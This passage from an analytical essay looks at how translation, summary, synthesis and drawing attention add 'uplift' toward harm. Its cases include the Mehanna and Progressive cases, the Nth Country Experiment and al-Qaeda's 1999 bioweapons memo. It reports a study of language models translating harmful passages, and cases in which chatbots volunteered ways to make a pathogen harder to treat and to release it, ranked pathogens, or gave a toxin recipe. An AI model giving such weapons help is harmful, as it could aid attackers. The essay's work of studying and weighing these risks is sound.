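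Under this test, it does not matter whether the source text is public. Peter Margulies (2013), in *The First Circuit and the First Amendment*, gives the example of the collected works of Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's leader. The First Amendment would have protected Mehanna if he had compiled and distributed them entirely on his own initiative, but doing the same work at al-Qaeda's request could be a crime.

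At trial, the two sides therefore argued about Mehanna's relationship with al-Qaeda. The government presented evidence that al-Qaeda in Iraq had asked At-Tibyan to translate its online magazine and other material, and that Mehanna knew the site took such requests. Margulies quotes a message in which a contact at the site told Mehanna that "the cloud people" were asking for a translation of a message from "al doctoor". Al-Qaeda's media wing was called As-Sahaab, which means "the cloud", and the doctor was al-Zawahiri. Mehanna later suggested improvements to the al-Zawahiri video. The defence replied that he never translated the requested text, and that the prosecution had not claimed he translated the book or the Fallujah video on al-Qaeda's orders. It also objected that the prosecutors had told the jury, in effect, that translating anything al-Qaeda produced was coordination. Under that standard,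 a text's origin would have been enough to make its translator guilty, whatever his connection with the group.

The courts gave very little weight to evidence about the material's effect. The defence wanted an expert, Brian Glyn Williams, to rebut the government's testimony that jihadist videos win recruits. O'Toole excluded him, and the appeals court agreed, because the issue was whether Mehanna intended to help al-Qaeda produce the videos. Selya called their effectiveness as a recruiting tool a "non-issue" and said it was immaterial whether al-Qaeda made them to find recruits or to raise morale.

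Conversely, a translation can be very effective and still be legal. Segal and colleagues note that in *Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court was careful not to suggest that Congress could restrict independent speech, even if the government showed that it benefited a terrorist group. A translator's guilt can therefore depend on whether they worked at al-Qaeda's request or independently, not on whether the translation won al-Qaeda any recruits.

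The ACLU's lawyers proposed a test closer to uplift. They argued that the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to ban training because training gives a group a specific skill that it could foreseeably use for violence. Propaganda conveys only a message, so they called a translation of it "rhetorical support, not material support". They said the government could punish such advocacy only if it was meant and likely to incite imminent lawbreaking, or if the speaker was an active member of the group who intended to further its illegal aims. The distinction is sensible for anyone interested in capability, but the appeals court did not adopt it.

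### What the First Circuit left undecided

In November 2013 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, upheld all the convictions. The jury had returned a general verdict, which does not state the jury's reasons, and O'Toole had refused a defence request for a form that would have shown whether the jurors relied on protected speech. So nobody could be sure that the translations had contributed to the verdict. The government thought it very likely that they had not, because the jury had also convicted Mehanna of conspiring to kill, and that count depended on his trip to Yemen.

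The court handled this uncertainty by applying a 1991 precedent, *Griffin v. United States*. An appeals court may have to reverse a conviction if the judge let the jury convict on a ground that is wrong in law, but if one ground merely lacks evidence, the conviction stands as long as there is enough evidence for another. The First Circuit found O'Toole's explanation of coordination correct, and added that the law doesn't require a direct link between the speaker and the group. It then upheld the conviction because there was ample evidence about Yemen. It did not decide whether Mehanna had coordinated his translations with al-Qaeda, so it left open whether they were a crime or protected speech.

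Commentators disagreed about how much that settled. Marty Lederman argued in a Just Security post, *Avoidance of the First Amendment Questions in the Mehanna Case*, that the court had avoided those questions, and a post on Lawfare agreed. Margulies replied that the court could not have upheld the verdict without approving the jury instructions, so it had given some guidance about speech. Both descriptions are accurate, because the court approved a rule but did not apply it to the translations. Margulies thought the evidence of coordination was sufficient. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014 (*Mehanna v. United States*).

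In October 2025 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, went further when it upheld the conviction of Benjamin Carpenter, whose organisation translated and published propaganda for ISIS, the Islamic State group. Bloomberg Law's *ISIS Propaganda Translator’s Terrorism Support Conviction Upheld* (2025) reports the court's holding that translation is a "service" under the material-support law. The court relied on the Supreme Court's description of a service as "concerted activity" in support of someone else, and found that Carpenter's help in making ISIS videos met that description. The ruling makes the legal risk to translators clearer than Mehanna's case did, but the test is still whether the translator worked with the group.

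Mehanna's conviction is not evidence for or against uplift. The jurors could find him guilty without believing that any English reader had become more capable of anything, or that the texts were hard to get. The most useful fact in the record is that al-Qaeda in Iraq asked for translations. The group wanted English-speaking readers and evidently thought that publishing in Arabic would not reach them, and it was in a good position to know. The courts had no reason to find out how many readers it gained.

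### Translators' codes and language models

Chu and colleagues report that the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession. They give material related to weapon production as an example. On this account, the duty depends on the content and its likely effects, so it would apply to a text from a public library as much as to a secret one, even if another translator would take the job.

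Such a rule needs to allow for context. A prosecutor who wants an English-speaking jury to understand an Arabic threat has to hire a translator, and the translation serves the public interest even though the text is a threat. A human translator usually knows who the client is and can ask what the work is for.

Before machine translation, someone who could not read a dangerous document had to involve another person, who might refuse, ask awkward questions or call the police. A person planning a crime couldn't ask just any bilingual acquaintance, even though many people know both Arabic and English, as Mehanna's lawyers pointed out when they denied that his conversational Arabic made him an expert. Translation software removes the need to trust anyone, as well as the cost and delay of using a human translator.

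Chu and colleagues believe a conscientious translator would refuse harmful texts, and they tested whether language models do the same. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions and then answers to them, in ten categories covering hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and these became the test passages. They paired each passage with nine tasks that are harmless in themselves, such as translating it into traditional Chinese, summarising it or polishing it. They gave every combination to nine models, the newest from late 2025, and collected 12,213 responses from each. They then used the same classifier to judge the responses.

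Averaged over the nine models, the harmful-response rate was 0.512 for translation, 0.400 for summarisation and 0.319 for polishing. The classifier therefore flagged, on average, a model's translations of about 695 of the 1,357 passages. The rates were only 0.095 and 0.071 for two writing tasks that relied mainly on the models' own knowledge. Rates also varied widely by model, averaging 0.043 across all nine tasks for Llama 3 and 0.448 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.2 scored 0.355, compared with 0.217 for the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the paper treats this as a decline in safety.

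These rates measure whether the output is harmful by the classifier's standards, not whether anyone gained an ability. A faithful translation of a hateful passage is also hateful, so a perfect translator that never refused should score close to 1. A lower score might mean that the model refused, that it toned the passage down, or that the classifier missed something. (When the researchers compared classifiers with human judgements, the better ones were right about 80% of the time.) Comparisons between tasks are ambiguous too, because summaries may score lower than translations simply by leaving out the most lurid sentences.

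The study also didn't have anyone try to use the outputs, or compare them with what a person could produce using a dictionary or a free translation program. Most of the categories would not suit such a comparison anyway, because a graphic description of violence or a paragraph of abuse doesn't teach the reader to do much. A user who supplies an English passage and receives it in Chinese has presumably understood it already, but may gain a Chinese-speaking audience. Chu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model exposes French speakers to English advice on bullying by translating it.

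The paper's judgement that the models failed depends on its view of what models should do. OpenAI permits its models to translate supplied text, so at least some of GPT-5.2's "harmful responses" may be the behaviour OpenAI intended. The disagreement is over whether a model should behave like a professional with a code of ethics or like a dictionary, and measuring the rate of harmful responses can't resolve that.

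### When translation adds much and when it adds little

The study offers some evidence about what a refused user could use instead. Qwen3, whose weights anyone can download, produced a flagged translation for 95.6% of the passages. If a stricter model refuses to translate an English passage into Chinese, the user can get it translated elsewhere for free. The harmful translations also stayed close to their sources, averaging 4.94 out of 5 on a measure of how much of a response comes from the supplied text. Another language model assigned those scores, and they don't measure the accuracy of the Chinese. But the models evidently worked from the passages they were given and added very little.

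This was an easy test, however. The passages were clean, typed English, averaging about 311 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and English and Chinese are among the languages with the most written text for a model to learn from. The result can't be extended to a blurred scan, a recording in a regional dialect or a language with few books. A free program may fail on all of these, and a reader who doesn't know the language may not notice, because the wrong sentences will often be fluent.

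Whether a free program's translation is good enough also depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone who wants the gist of *39 Ways* loses little if the program confuses two words for courage. In a technical procedure, one dropped "not" or one wrong unit may ruin the result. A better model can therefore add a good deal to a technical text that a free program has already made readable, because the reader can rely on the details, while the same improvement in accuracy would hardly matter for propaganda.

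A language barrier also makes texts harder to find. A person who knows no Arabic can't write a sensible Arabic query or tell which search results are sermons and which are manuals. Publishing a translation helps with this because English speakers can then find it through an ordinary search or on a site they already visit, as they could with Mehanna's translations on At-Tibyan. Translating a text that a user has pasted in doesn't, because the user has already found it.

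The invented five-step chain used earlier shows the difference. Without help, the reader's chance of success was 0.1%, and a private translation raised it to 0.5%. If someone instead publishes the translation where this reader is sure to see it, the chance of finding it rises from 0.5 to 1 as well, and the result is 1%. Now give the reader a free translation program. The starting chance becomes 0.46%, so a private translation by a better model adds almost nothing, but the published one still more than doubles it. If these figures are roughly right, free programs have removed most of the value of having a text translated and much less of the value of having it published in one's own language. (Translation for mass propaganda multiplies this effect over a large audience.)

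Translation thus adds little when the reader knows the language, when a decent translation is already easy to find, or when the text is clean, in a major language, and a free program can translate it well enough. Most requests to translate a pasted document probably fall into one of these groups, and for them OpenAI's reasoning is sound. The same would now be true of *39 Ways*, since an English speaker who had the Arabic text could get a readable version in minutes without Mehanna's help.

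Translation adds a lot when the reader has no other way to read the text and could use what is in it. The worst case is translating an obscure technical document for a trained specialist from a language that free programs garble, since the language may be the specialist's only obstacle.

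## Summary, synthesis and the 1979 hydrogen bomb article

A person who can read everything published on a subject may still not know which parts matter. A summary selects those parts, and a synthesis also combines several sources into one account. In March 1979 the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, to stop it from publishing a synthesis by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used no classified documents.

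Morland was a freelance writer, anti-nuclear activist and former Air Force pilot with little training in physics. He read the open literature, toured weapons plants and interviewed scientists and officials until he had an account he believed was right. In late February the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret. They offered to help rewrite that portion so the magazine could publish the rest, but the editors declined.

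### The arguments in court

Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) set out both sides' arguments. The government claimed that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also made the broader claim that it could censor even information from public sources if the facts became dangerous enough when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". It asked the court to compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new article, which is close to what AI policy writers now call marginal risk.

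The magazine replied, in Warren's paraphrase, that the article only contained data "readily available to any diligent seeker" and that other nations either had the data or could get it. The word "diligent" weakens the argument because it limits the claim to people willing and able to do what Morland did.

On 26 March Warren barred the magazine from publishing the disputed parts while the case went on. He had found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe had also said, in a sworn statement for the government, that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew these concepts. Warren did not think all the facts were public, so the ruling is an imperfect precedent for the view that combining public facts can be harmful.

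But Warren also explained why the defence would have been incomplete even for the public parts. Morland needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and he had to ask the right questions or make "the correct educated guesses". Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type the United States used. If so, Morland added something by choosing correctly among possibilities anyone could read about, since readers could not have known from the published guesses alone which one to believe.

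Warren gave two examples of how much the reader matters. The British physicist G. I. Taylor worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine that millions of other people could have looked at without learning anything similar. In the late 1930s, a French team left an elementary point out of its work on chain reactions, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

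Warren thought the article would provide only modest uplift. Nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, he wrote, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of capable scientists. But the article might let a medium-sized nation move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He considered the time saved important enough to rule against the magazine, because a mistake in its favour could contribute to nuclear war, whereas a mistake against it could be corrected later.

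Some of his evidence was weak. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American one, and took this as a sign that the information was not easy to get. But most countries lacked the industry to build one or did not want to, so the small number is little evidence of how hard the idea was to find.

The case ended before a higher court could rule. In September 1979 another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine published the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says Warren's opinion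 still serves as a precedent in classification cases, although a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

Hansen's letter gives the magazine's argument some support, since a second outsider had reached a similar account. However, he had been following the case, and anyone interested could already infer from the lawsuit that Morland had got something right. It is hard to know whether the article then helped any country, because a government that used it would have had little reason to say so.

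### Secret compilations of unclassified facts

Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The restriction applies no matter who produced the data, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that the Act covers even academic researchers.

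Nuclear weapons are the main exception in a classification system that otherwise rests almost entirely on presidential orders, as Lauren Harper explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The current order is Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, described it in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

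Under section 1.7(e) of the order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not reveal and that meets the usual standard for secrecy. That standard includes a reasonable expectation that disclosure would damage national security. Obama's order covers only information that the government owns, controls or had produced, so officials could not use it against a writer like Morland who combined library books. But the rule rests on the government's broader claim in his case, that a combination can be harmful when its parts are not. The previous order had the same wording, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the US Navy told its officials to consider using the rule because of the volume of data the Navy stored and transmitted.

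Specialists disagree about whether the rule makes sense. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on classification policy based on a 1992 article, argues that officials should not classify a compilation whose compiler has added nothing of substance, because an adversary who can get the pieces can also put them together. On this view, if the compilation reveals a secret, officials made a mistake earlier by leaving every piece unclassified.

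The chapter supports this by arguing that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, and any number of zeros adds up to zero. But items released together can do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. A burglar can open a safe with all ten digits of its code in the right order, even though any single digit is almost worthless to him.

A better argument in the same chapter is that officials should assume any reader is highly qualified and already knows everything unclassified on the subject. A plain compilation gives such a reader no uplift, because they already know its contents. This assumption is sensible for a foreign intelligence service but poor for chatbot users, very few of whom have read all the unclassified material on any subject.

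Even with this demanding baseline, the chapter accepts that some compilations add value. A clerk can map land ownership from public records, but compiling a chemistry handbook takes an expert who can decide which published values are reliable. A review article also depends on its author's judgement of other people's work. Officials can classify what the expert has added if it is sensitive enough. Warren made much the same distinction when he pointed to the expertise that Morland needed.

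The order of items can also add information. In a 1978 case described in the chapter, someone requested a list of National Security Council studies. The court let the government withhold even the unclassified titles, because a dated, sequential list would show foreign analysts which issues worried the president and when. But the court left open a later request for a list in "scrambled" order. A model that arranges scattered documents into a timeline may therefore, without adding any new facts, reveal something that none of the documents contains.

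### What trained physicists did with public sources

The best evidence that public sources can be enough to design a nuclear weapon comes from a secret American project, the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964, officials wanted to know how easily another country could design one. Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, gave the task to physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and allowed them to use only unclassified sources. Three people took part in all, working part-time, and after about three years they had a "credible" design. They learned only after their last briefing that it would probably have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the project.

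This is good evidence for *The Progressive*'s view that capable governments could work such things out themselves. It is weaker evidence about the hydrogen bomb, because the physicists designed a simpler kind of weapon and thought that nobody could produce a credible hydrogen bomb design without testing it.

The project provides very little evidence about untrained readers. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, suggested that they could not. These three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The laboratory had picked them for their ability to do independent research, and it let them use its computers. In the invented five-step chain used earlier, they resemble the trained specialist, whose chances of selecting the right material and correcting its errors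 are close to 1. Everyone else in the 1960s had access to the same books, but for most people those two chances would have been close to 0.

The physicists also produced only a design. The National Security Archive notes that access to nuclear material is still the biggest barrier to building a weapon. The experiment's estimates assumed a plant costing about $60 million and a staff of several hundred. Building a weapon also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Frank told his audiences that most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer than blueprints.

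The experiment can't show how much time a good summary of the literature would have saved, because no second team received one. A summary could have saved the original team at most the roughly three person-years its work took. That is a small amount by the standards of the Manhattan Project. According to *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a guideline for declassifying the project's results used an effort of 15 person-years. For less able readers, the saving could be larger, or it could be nothing if they would have failed even with the summary.

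The Department of Energy evidently thinks that a selection of useful sources would help somebody. The National Security Archive found that when the department's reviewers released the project's report, they withheld the bibliography and all discussion of the unclassified publications the physicists had used. Anyone could lawfully read those publications, but from the list, a reader could learn which few, out of a very large literature, had been useful to people who succeeded. A model that only recommends reading can provide the same kind of help without repeating a sentence from any source.

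The laboratory took similar care to keep its staff from giving anything away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", so the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. The result therefore applies to people working from texts alone. A user who can ask a model whether a guess looks right has a source of help that the laboratory excluded.

### Simplified texts and untrained readers

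A large randomised trial gives some idea of what AI rewriting does for people without training. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, had Google's Gemini model simplify 31 short texts while keeping as much of their content as possible. They recruited 4,563 people and excluded anyone with a background in the subject they would be reading about. Participants read the original text, the simplified one or both. Half the groups could look back at the text while answering questions. Each text came with two five-option multiple-choice questions.

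Among people who could look back at the texts, those with the originals answered 44.3% of questions correctly and those with the simplified versions answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about the same for people who could not look back, although they scored lower overall.

These percentages include lucky guesses. If people guess at random among the five options when they don't understand a question, they get 20% of those questions right, so the share they understood is roughly (accuracy − 0.2) / 0.8. By that estimate, understanding rose from about 30% to 35%, a real but modest improvement of about a sixth.

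The effect varied greatly by type of text: 14.6 points for biomedical research articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The overall average was only 3.9, so readers must have done worse with the simplified versions in the remaining two areas, biology and literature, by about two points on average. Guidroz and colleagues also found that simplification tended to help most with the questions readers of the original found hardest. That fits the biomedical result, since those articles were full of technical terms.

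The biomedical figure, however, comes from only five articles and ten questions. Accuracy rose by 38, 28 and 28 points on three of the questions, and these account for nearly two-thirds of the biomedical gain. Five different articles might therefore have given a very different number.

The simplified version of one of these three passages, about a lung disease, explained what emphysema and fibrosis are, which the original did not. When developing the system, Guidroz and colleagues penalised false or off-topic additions, but not accurate explanations. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from added background knowledge rather than plainer wording. Anyone applying a rule that lets a model paraphrase but not add anything, such as OpenAI's exception for supplied text, would have to decide whether a definition counts as an addition.

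Participants also became more confident, including in biology and literature, where the averages suggest their understanding did not improve. Unjustified confidence could cause someone following a dangerous procedure to fail or have an accident. But it could also lead someone to attempt something the original would have discouraged.

The study has other limits for this purpose. The participants were paid survey-takers with no particular wish to understand the texts, and some probably hurried. A motivated reader might gain more by paying closer attention, or less because they would work through the original anyway. The study also used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Finally, answering a question about a passage is much easier than doing what the passage describes.

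Most importantly, Guidroz and colleagues shortened the texts after an early pilot found that long ones could turn the task from understanding into searching for the relevant part. This made sense for a study of simplification, but it removed the work that a summary saves. The trial therefore shows that plainer wording helps untrained readers somewhat, and a lot with some technical passages, but it doesn't measure how much a model helps by finding one useful page in a hundred.

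### Summaries with and without the working detail

As with the invented Hungarian report, the effect of a summary depends on what the summariser leaves out. The Department of Energy offered to rewrite parts of Morland's article to remove the working detail. Readers would still have learned that an amateur had pieced together an official secret, and what he thought of the policy. Historians can similarly learn from the released summary report on the Nth Country Experiment who took part, how long they needed and what they concluded, but nobody could use it to design a weapon. The executive order encourages the same division by directing officials to put a small classified portion in an addendum where practicable.

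Other summaries keep only the details of what works, and a model can draw these from many sources at once. Suppose it reads forty papers on a hazardous process and produces one page describing the method that worked. That page lets the reader skip the "blind alleys", which is what worried Warren. It might contain less than 1% of the original text and still be more dangerous than the forty papers together.

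Length is therefore a bad guide to risk, and the gain depends on the reader. An expert may not need such a page, as the Nth Country experiment suggests, and a novice who could never carry out the method gains nothing from it. The people who gain most have enough skill to follow a correct method but not enough to recognise one among forty papers.

How much the reader gains also depends on whether the model is right. If the forty papers disagree and the model only lists their methods, the reader still has to choose one. If the model picks the correct method, it has done what Warren credited Morland with doing. But the reader may end up worse off if the model confidently presents a wrong one.

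### Synthesis as ordinary scholarship

This can look like an attack on normal intellectual work. Historians, journalists and scientists routinely combine public facts, and nobody expects a review article to require government permission. Warren believed his order was the first of its kind against a publication in American history, and he did not welcome that.

The objection is right about how people should treat synthesis in general, since most of it concerns harmless subjects, and even in dangerous fields a good review helps doctors, regulators and engineers. But it does not show that synthesis adds nothing. Scholars get credit for a review because readers could not easily have produced it themselves, even though every paper it cites was already in the library. Someone who defends synthesis as valuable can't also say its uplift must be zero because the facts were public. They can say the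 benefits are worth the risk, which is usually true, but then they have to weigh the risk in each case.

Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that publication had benefits. Knoll said it would show that the country's security did not rest on "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". Warren replied that the public could debate nuclear policy without technical details. He was probably right about most of the debate, but his reply doesn't fully answer Knoll, because readers can't check a writer's claim to have found an official secret in public sources if he leaves the secret out.

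The editors' lawyer, Earl Munson, told the court that they would not compromise, according to the Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). A model that refuses to write a page of working detail restricts a writer much less than a court order does. The writer can still do the research and publish the result, and the refusal carries no legal penalty.

The benefit Knoll described also comes from publication. Critics and officials could read Morland's article and argue about it, but a model's answer reaches only the person who asked, unless that person publishes it. Still, a journalist like Morland would now probably use a model for much of the reading. If it declined to tell him which of the published designs was right, he would have to visit the plants and ask people, as Morland did in 1979.

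## Drawing attention to a danger

The hypothetical five-step chain described earlier begins with finding a document, so it assumes that the person already knows what to look for. Many people who want to cause harm don't know that. A politician, a newspaper or an AI model can help them choose by pointing to one known danger among many, without revealing anything new.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk created when someone draws attention to especially potent ideas or data that are already "known". He distinguishes it from a data hazard, which comes from spreading specific data such as a blueprint for a weapon, and an idea hazard, which comes from spreading a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in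 finding the best one. Anyone who points out a few potent ones does part of that search for the adversary.

Pointing out that the material is already available doesn't rebut this concern, because an attention hazard exists only when it is. But Bostrom set out only to catalogue ways information can cause harm, not to estimate how common or serious they are or to weigh them against the benefits of information.

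Drawing attention to a danger can help someone who is already looking for a method choose a better one, which is uplift. It can also lead someone to try who otherwise would not have, which adds an attempt without making it more likely to succeed. Both increase expected harm, but a test of ability can detect only the first, and some tests miss even that. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists choosing the weapon type, agent and target as the first steps of an attack, but in the study it describes, the researchers made those choices for the participants. This makes the participants' plans easier to compare, but it also prevents the study from measuring any help a model would have given with those choices.

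### The memo from Kabul

The best-known evidence for attention hazards comes from a desktop computer used mainly by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan in 2001, bought it and a second computer for $1,100 when he needed to replace a smashed laptop. According to his later account in *The Atlantic*, quoted by ArtsJournal (2004), a thief had taken both computers from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell.

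Accounts of the theft differ slightly, but there is little reason to doubt the files. *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* (Fox News) reports that US officials confirmed to the Journal that they were authentic. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) describes hundreds of documents covering more than four years, including a letter requesting an interview with the anti-Taliban commander Ahmed Shah Massoud for a journalist called Karim Touzani. Two men posing as journalists, one with a passport in that name, killed Massoud on 9 September 2001. It seems unlikely that anyone would forge all this to sell a second-hand computer.

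Al-Zawahiri sent the memo to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, on 15 April 1999. He had read most of a book about biological and chemical weapons. He called them extremely dangerous, yet admitted that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he wrote, by worrying again and again in public that such weapons were simple to make from materials that are easy to get. The memo is publicly available mainly through Cullison's article, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes at length.

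Al-Zawahiri also found further reading through the book, and he attached a list of journal articles and other books for Atif to obtain. The Department of Energy was trying to prevent this kind of help when it withheld the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment.

In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, Leitenberg (2005) identifies the enemy's warning that al-Zawahiri referred to as a television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary, in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. The Combating Terrorism Center's article says only that al-Zawahiri was "possibly" referring to Cohen.

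### What al-Qaeda achieved

Atif and al-Zawahiri started a chemical and biological weapons programme the next month, called "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri soon judged the early work "wasted effort and money", according to Leitenberg.

The memo had recommended finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest approach, and al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate. He gathered information in Europe but could not get a dangerous strain of anthrax or vaccines to protect staff, and he complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, who had only a bachelor's degree, spent several months in 2001 working on a laboratory near Kandahar before the American-led invasion ended the project. Leitenberg concluded that the group apparently never obtained a pathogen or began laboratory work.

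The group had plenty of reading material. Petro and Relman's *Understanding Threats to Scientific Openness* (2003) came with a list of 11 books and 21 journal papers from a training camp near Kandahar, and discussed what such finds revealed about terrorists' use of open science. Nearly all of the texts dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and Leitenberg thought half of the books would have been of little practical use.

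Others believe the programme got further. In March 2005, a US presidential commission cited intelligence that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed agent, though it admitted that questions remained about the intelligence's reliability. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that the group obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped it. Leitenberg was not persuaded by the commission's account, and a commission member told him to be as sceptical of this intelligence as of the earlier claims about Iraq's biological weapons. Even in the more alarming accounts, al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack on the United States.

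If the warnings did prompt the programme, they led to an attempt that might not otherwise have happened. But the attempt was unlikely to succeed, because noticing a weapon did not give the group a strain, a competent team or tacit knowledge.

### What one memo can prove

Al-Zawahiri may also have been wrong about where the idea came from. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to a Japanese cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, someone who claimed to have sat on al-Qaeda's ruling council wrote instead that the group first wanted such weapons to deter the United States, and preferred nuclear ones. Harmouch reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. So al-Qaeda probably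 wanted some weapon of mass destruction well before April 1999, and the warnings can explain at most why it turned to biological weapons.

He also had a reason to emphasise the enemy's fear, since he was trying to interest a colleague in a new project. The memo comes from a group that acted on the warnings, and nobody knows how many other groups heard them and ignored them, or how many laboratories improved their security because of them.

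The memo is also an imperfect example of an attention hazard because attention hazards, like all information hazards, involve true information, and part of what caught al-Zawahiri's interest was the false idea that these weapons are simple to make. Al-Qaeda discovered that they are not. Leitenberg calls Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated, and argues that inflated warnings "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences". The memo is therefore better evidence against exaggerated warnings than against accurate ones. An accurate warning would have mentioned that even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of experts, had serious difficulties, which might have put al-Zawahiri off.

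A bad tip could even reduce harm, if it diverts a group from methods that work. That probably didn't happen here, because a budget of a few thousand dollars diverted very little, and the September 11 attacks went ahead.

Still, al-Zawahiri, a senior terrorist writing privately, credited public warnings with drawing al-Qaeda's attention to a kind of weapon that books had described for decades. His memo is strong evidence that, at least as he remembered it, those published descriptions had not been enough to interest the group.

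### Answers to questions nobody asked

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who co-wrote the 2003 article on al-Qaeda's reading, was testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. He told The New York Times for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) that the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen harder to treat, then proposed where and how to release it. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said.

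That is a different kind of help from answering a question quickly. Someone who never wonders about a particular weakness won't look it up with a search engine. The chatbot Relman tested apparently supplied both the question and the answer. He did not name the company that made it because of a confidentiality agreement, so there is no public reply about his case. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

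Companies did reply about other transcripts in the article. Google's Gemini had given Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a list of five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry, with an estimate of the economic damage from each. Google answered that its biologists had reviewed the chats, which came from an earlier model, and found the information publicly available and not harmful. Anthropic's Claude had given Esvelt a recipe for a new rodent toxin, which he thought a biologist could easily adapt to people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that plausible-sounding text is very different from "giving someone what they'd need to act". OpenAI said a third transcript did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

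All five diseases can be in veterinary textbooks without any textbook ranking them for someone who wants to do damage, so Google's point about availability doesn't settle the matter. But some selections of this kind are public too. Petro's *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community* mentions the US government's Select Agent List, which names more than three dozen potential bioterror agents so that laboratories handling them can follow special rules. If an official list already singles out a disease, a chatbot that names it draws little further attention to it. The chatbot adds more if it explains which item on the list would suit a particular user's aims, or suggests something that no list includes.

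Sanderford's reply is about whether the user could act on the output, and al-Qaeda's failure supports her for most users. Her reply is less reassuring about specialists, because a suggestion is most useful to people who could do everything except think of it. The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts. One of them, Jens Kuhn, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because turning a virus into a weapon is a major problem even for people who can make the virus. Another, Gustavo Palacios, doubted that an amateur could follow the instructions but worried about experienced users.

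The transcripts don't show how often this happens. Experts chose which ones to share, and readers can't tell how many conversations produced nothing of interest. No one compared the experts' results with what they could have thought of unaided.

### Esvelt's test with mirror bacteria

An earlier experiment, reported in Esvelt (2025), *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, made that comparison on a small scale and got a quite different result. It used a forthcoming 299-page report warning that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, could be catastrophic. Before the report came out, Esvelt asked twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of it, to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria.

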